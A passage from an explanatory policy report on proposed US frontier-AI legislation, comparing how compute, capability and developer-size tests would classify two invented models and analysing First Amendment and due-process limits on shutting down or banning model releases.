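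The FRONTIER Act's definition would also affect disputes like the one over Fable 5. Officials must disregard information that people can get in much the same form from another source, unless that source is also a foundation model. Anthropic responded in June that weaker AI models found the same flaws, so this exclusion would not have helped it. The company could still have argued that such help was already "publicly available", a phrase in another part of the definition.

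Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping the decision away from officials, who had forced its models offline four months earlier. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* accuses the company of fearing enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust the executive branch with shutdown powers. That distrust is reasonable after the events of June, but it is a clearer reason to provide quick access to a judge than to make officials wait for one during an attack.

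Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the draft's provision on state laws, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance, because it overrode so much state law.

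None of these proposals has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Hazel and Sequoia under each test

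A model's classification depends heavily on whether the test is computing power, capability or developer, as two invented models illustrate. Hazel is a small model that took 10^24 operations and about $1.7 million to train. It is excellent at hacking, and its developer is a start-up with 20 employees. Sequoia took 3 × 10^26 operations and $500 million to train, and is poor at hacking and weapons work. Its developer hosts it, earns $1 billion a year from it and spends $2 billion a year on AI.

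| Test | Hazel | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 operations | Only if the Commission adds it | Covered, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California and New York, 10^26 operations | Not covered | Covered |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, capability | Covered, if Commerce sets a hacking threshold that it meets | Probably not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, $1 billion a year | Not covered | Developer covered |
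| FRONTIER Act, computing and size | Not covered | Covered, with a framework and audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act, cost and revenue | Not covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's framework, computing and size | Not covered | Covered |

Only the capability test reliably identifies Hazel, the more dangerous of the two models. But somebody has to test the model first, and a start-up that no other law covers may publish the weights before that happens. The size and computing tests can be applied earlier, but they give the wrong result.

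If Sequoia's developer had also made Hazel, Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover Hazel, because it applies to everything the company does. The FRONTIER Act would not, because its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whoever makes them. This gap is serious because a large company can produce a small specialised model cheaply and already has the staff to test it.

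In principle, the European design handles Sequoia and Hazel best. Sequoia's developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add Hazel. But the Commission first has to learn that Hazel exists, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A short compulsory hacking test for any model meant for coding or security work, whatever its size, would find more models like Hazel. It would also burden many harmless start-ups, so it would have to be cheap and largely automatic.

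### Whether model weights are speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing Hazel's weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights.

Mark and Scher rely mainly on a dispute from the 1990s over Snuffle, an encryption program written by Daniel Bernstein. US officials treated it as a weapon that he needed a licence to export. A district court found that its source code, the form that programmers read and write, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed but did not extend that protection to object code, the form that instructs a machine. Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code because engineers discuss training algorithms with one another but don't convey ideas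 by reciting parameters.

The opposing argument is that a language model's function is itself expressive. A court can't easily separate a model's functional part from the part that produces language, as it could separate a skyscraper's foundations from its appearance in Mark and Scher's analogy. Mark and Scher accept that what people write with a model is probably protected as their own speech, and the Supreme Court also recognises the rights of listeners. A publisher could add that researchers learn from weights when they study a model's internals, which is one reason to publish them.

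The case for protecting model weights as speech is stronger for a university that publishes a model alongside its research than for a company that sells a finished product. There is no binding precedent on weights. The Bernstein ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

Even if weights are speech, a court could uphold a ban on releasing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did. The Sixth Circuit had written in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that a program's functions matter when judges weigh the government's interest. By that reasoning, officials would have a better case against Hazel if they showed that it breaks into real systems than if they objected to the information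 in its answers. A narrow ban on one model would also be easier to defend than a ban on all open weights.

Restricting a hosted service raises fewer legal difficulties, because the company sells the use of a machine and doesn't publish a file. The practical case for acting before release is strongest for open weights, because they can't be recalled, but that is also where the legal case is weakest.

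### What a fair procedure would need

Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before anyone hears it. According to Mark and Scher, secrecy rules for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts accept only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring approval before a model's release would be an administrative prior restraint, which they expect courts to allow if the procedure is fair.

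The Supreme Court described such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to go to court to justify a ban, could hold up the film only for a short, fixed time before then, and had to get a prompt final decision. Anthropic's draft comes close by requiring a judge's order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last up to 45 days, and judges normally can't review it until the Secretary makes it final. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 could have ended before any ordinary court challenge began.

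The FRONTIER Act has other protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to give notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary would also have to say what would end the order. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the evidence and prove the case. Final orders would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still cite a different reason, as Lutnick did with foreign military intelligence.

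The Constitution also requires due process when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher think this poses little danger to an approval system, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If Hazel's developer may publish unless officials object, an objection takes away an existing right and calls for notice and a hearing. If the developer needs approval first, it has less to lose, but it still needs published criteria and a deadline to know whether officials are treating it fairly. Because the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is secret, it would be a poor basis for a compulsory system.

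Congress would have to create the system itself, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Ordinary rule-making is also slow. Even the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write their first rules, and the leading models may change twice in that time. Congress could set the procedure in the statute and let officials update the tests.

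The timing of a hearing should differ between hosted and open models. A hearing can follow the shutdown of a hosted model, since the developer can restore access if it wins. For open weights, the hearing has to come before publication, so a missed deadline matters more. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer's petition counts as refused if officials don't answer it within five days. That may be tolerable after an incident, but in a system of advance approval, the same rule would let officials ban a model by doing nothing. Letting the developer publish when the deadline passes would avoid this, but an overworked office might then let through a model like Hazel.
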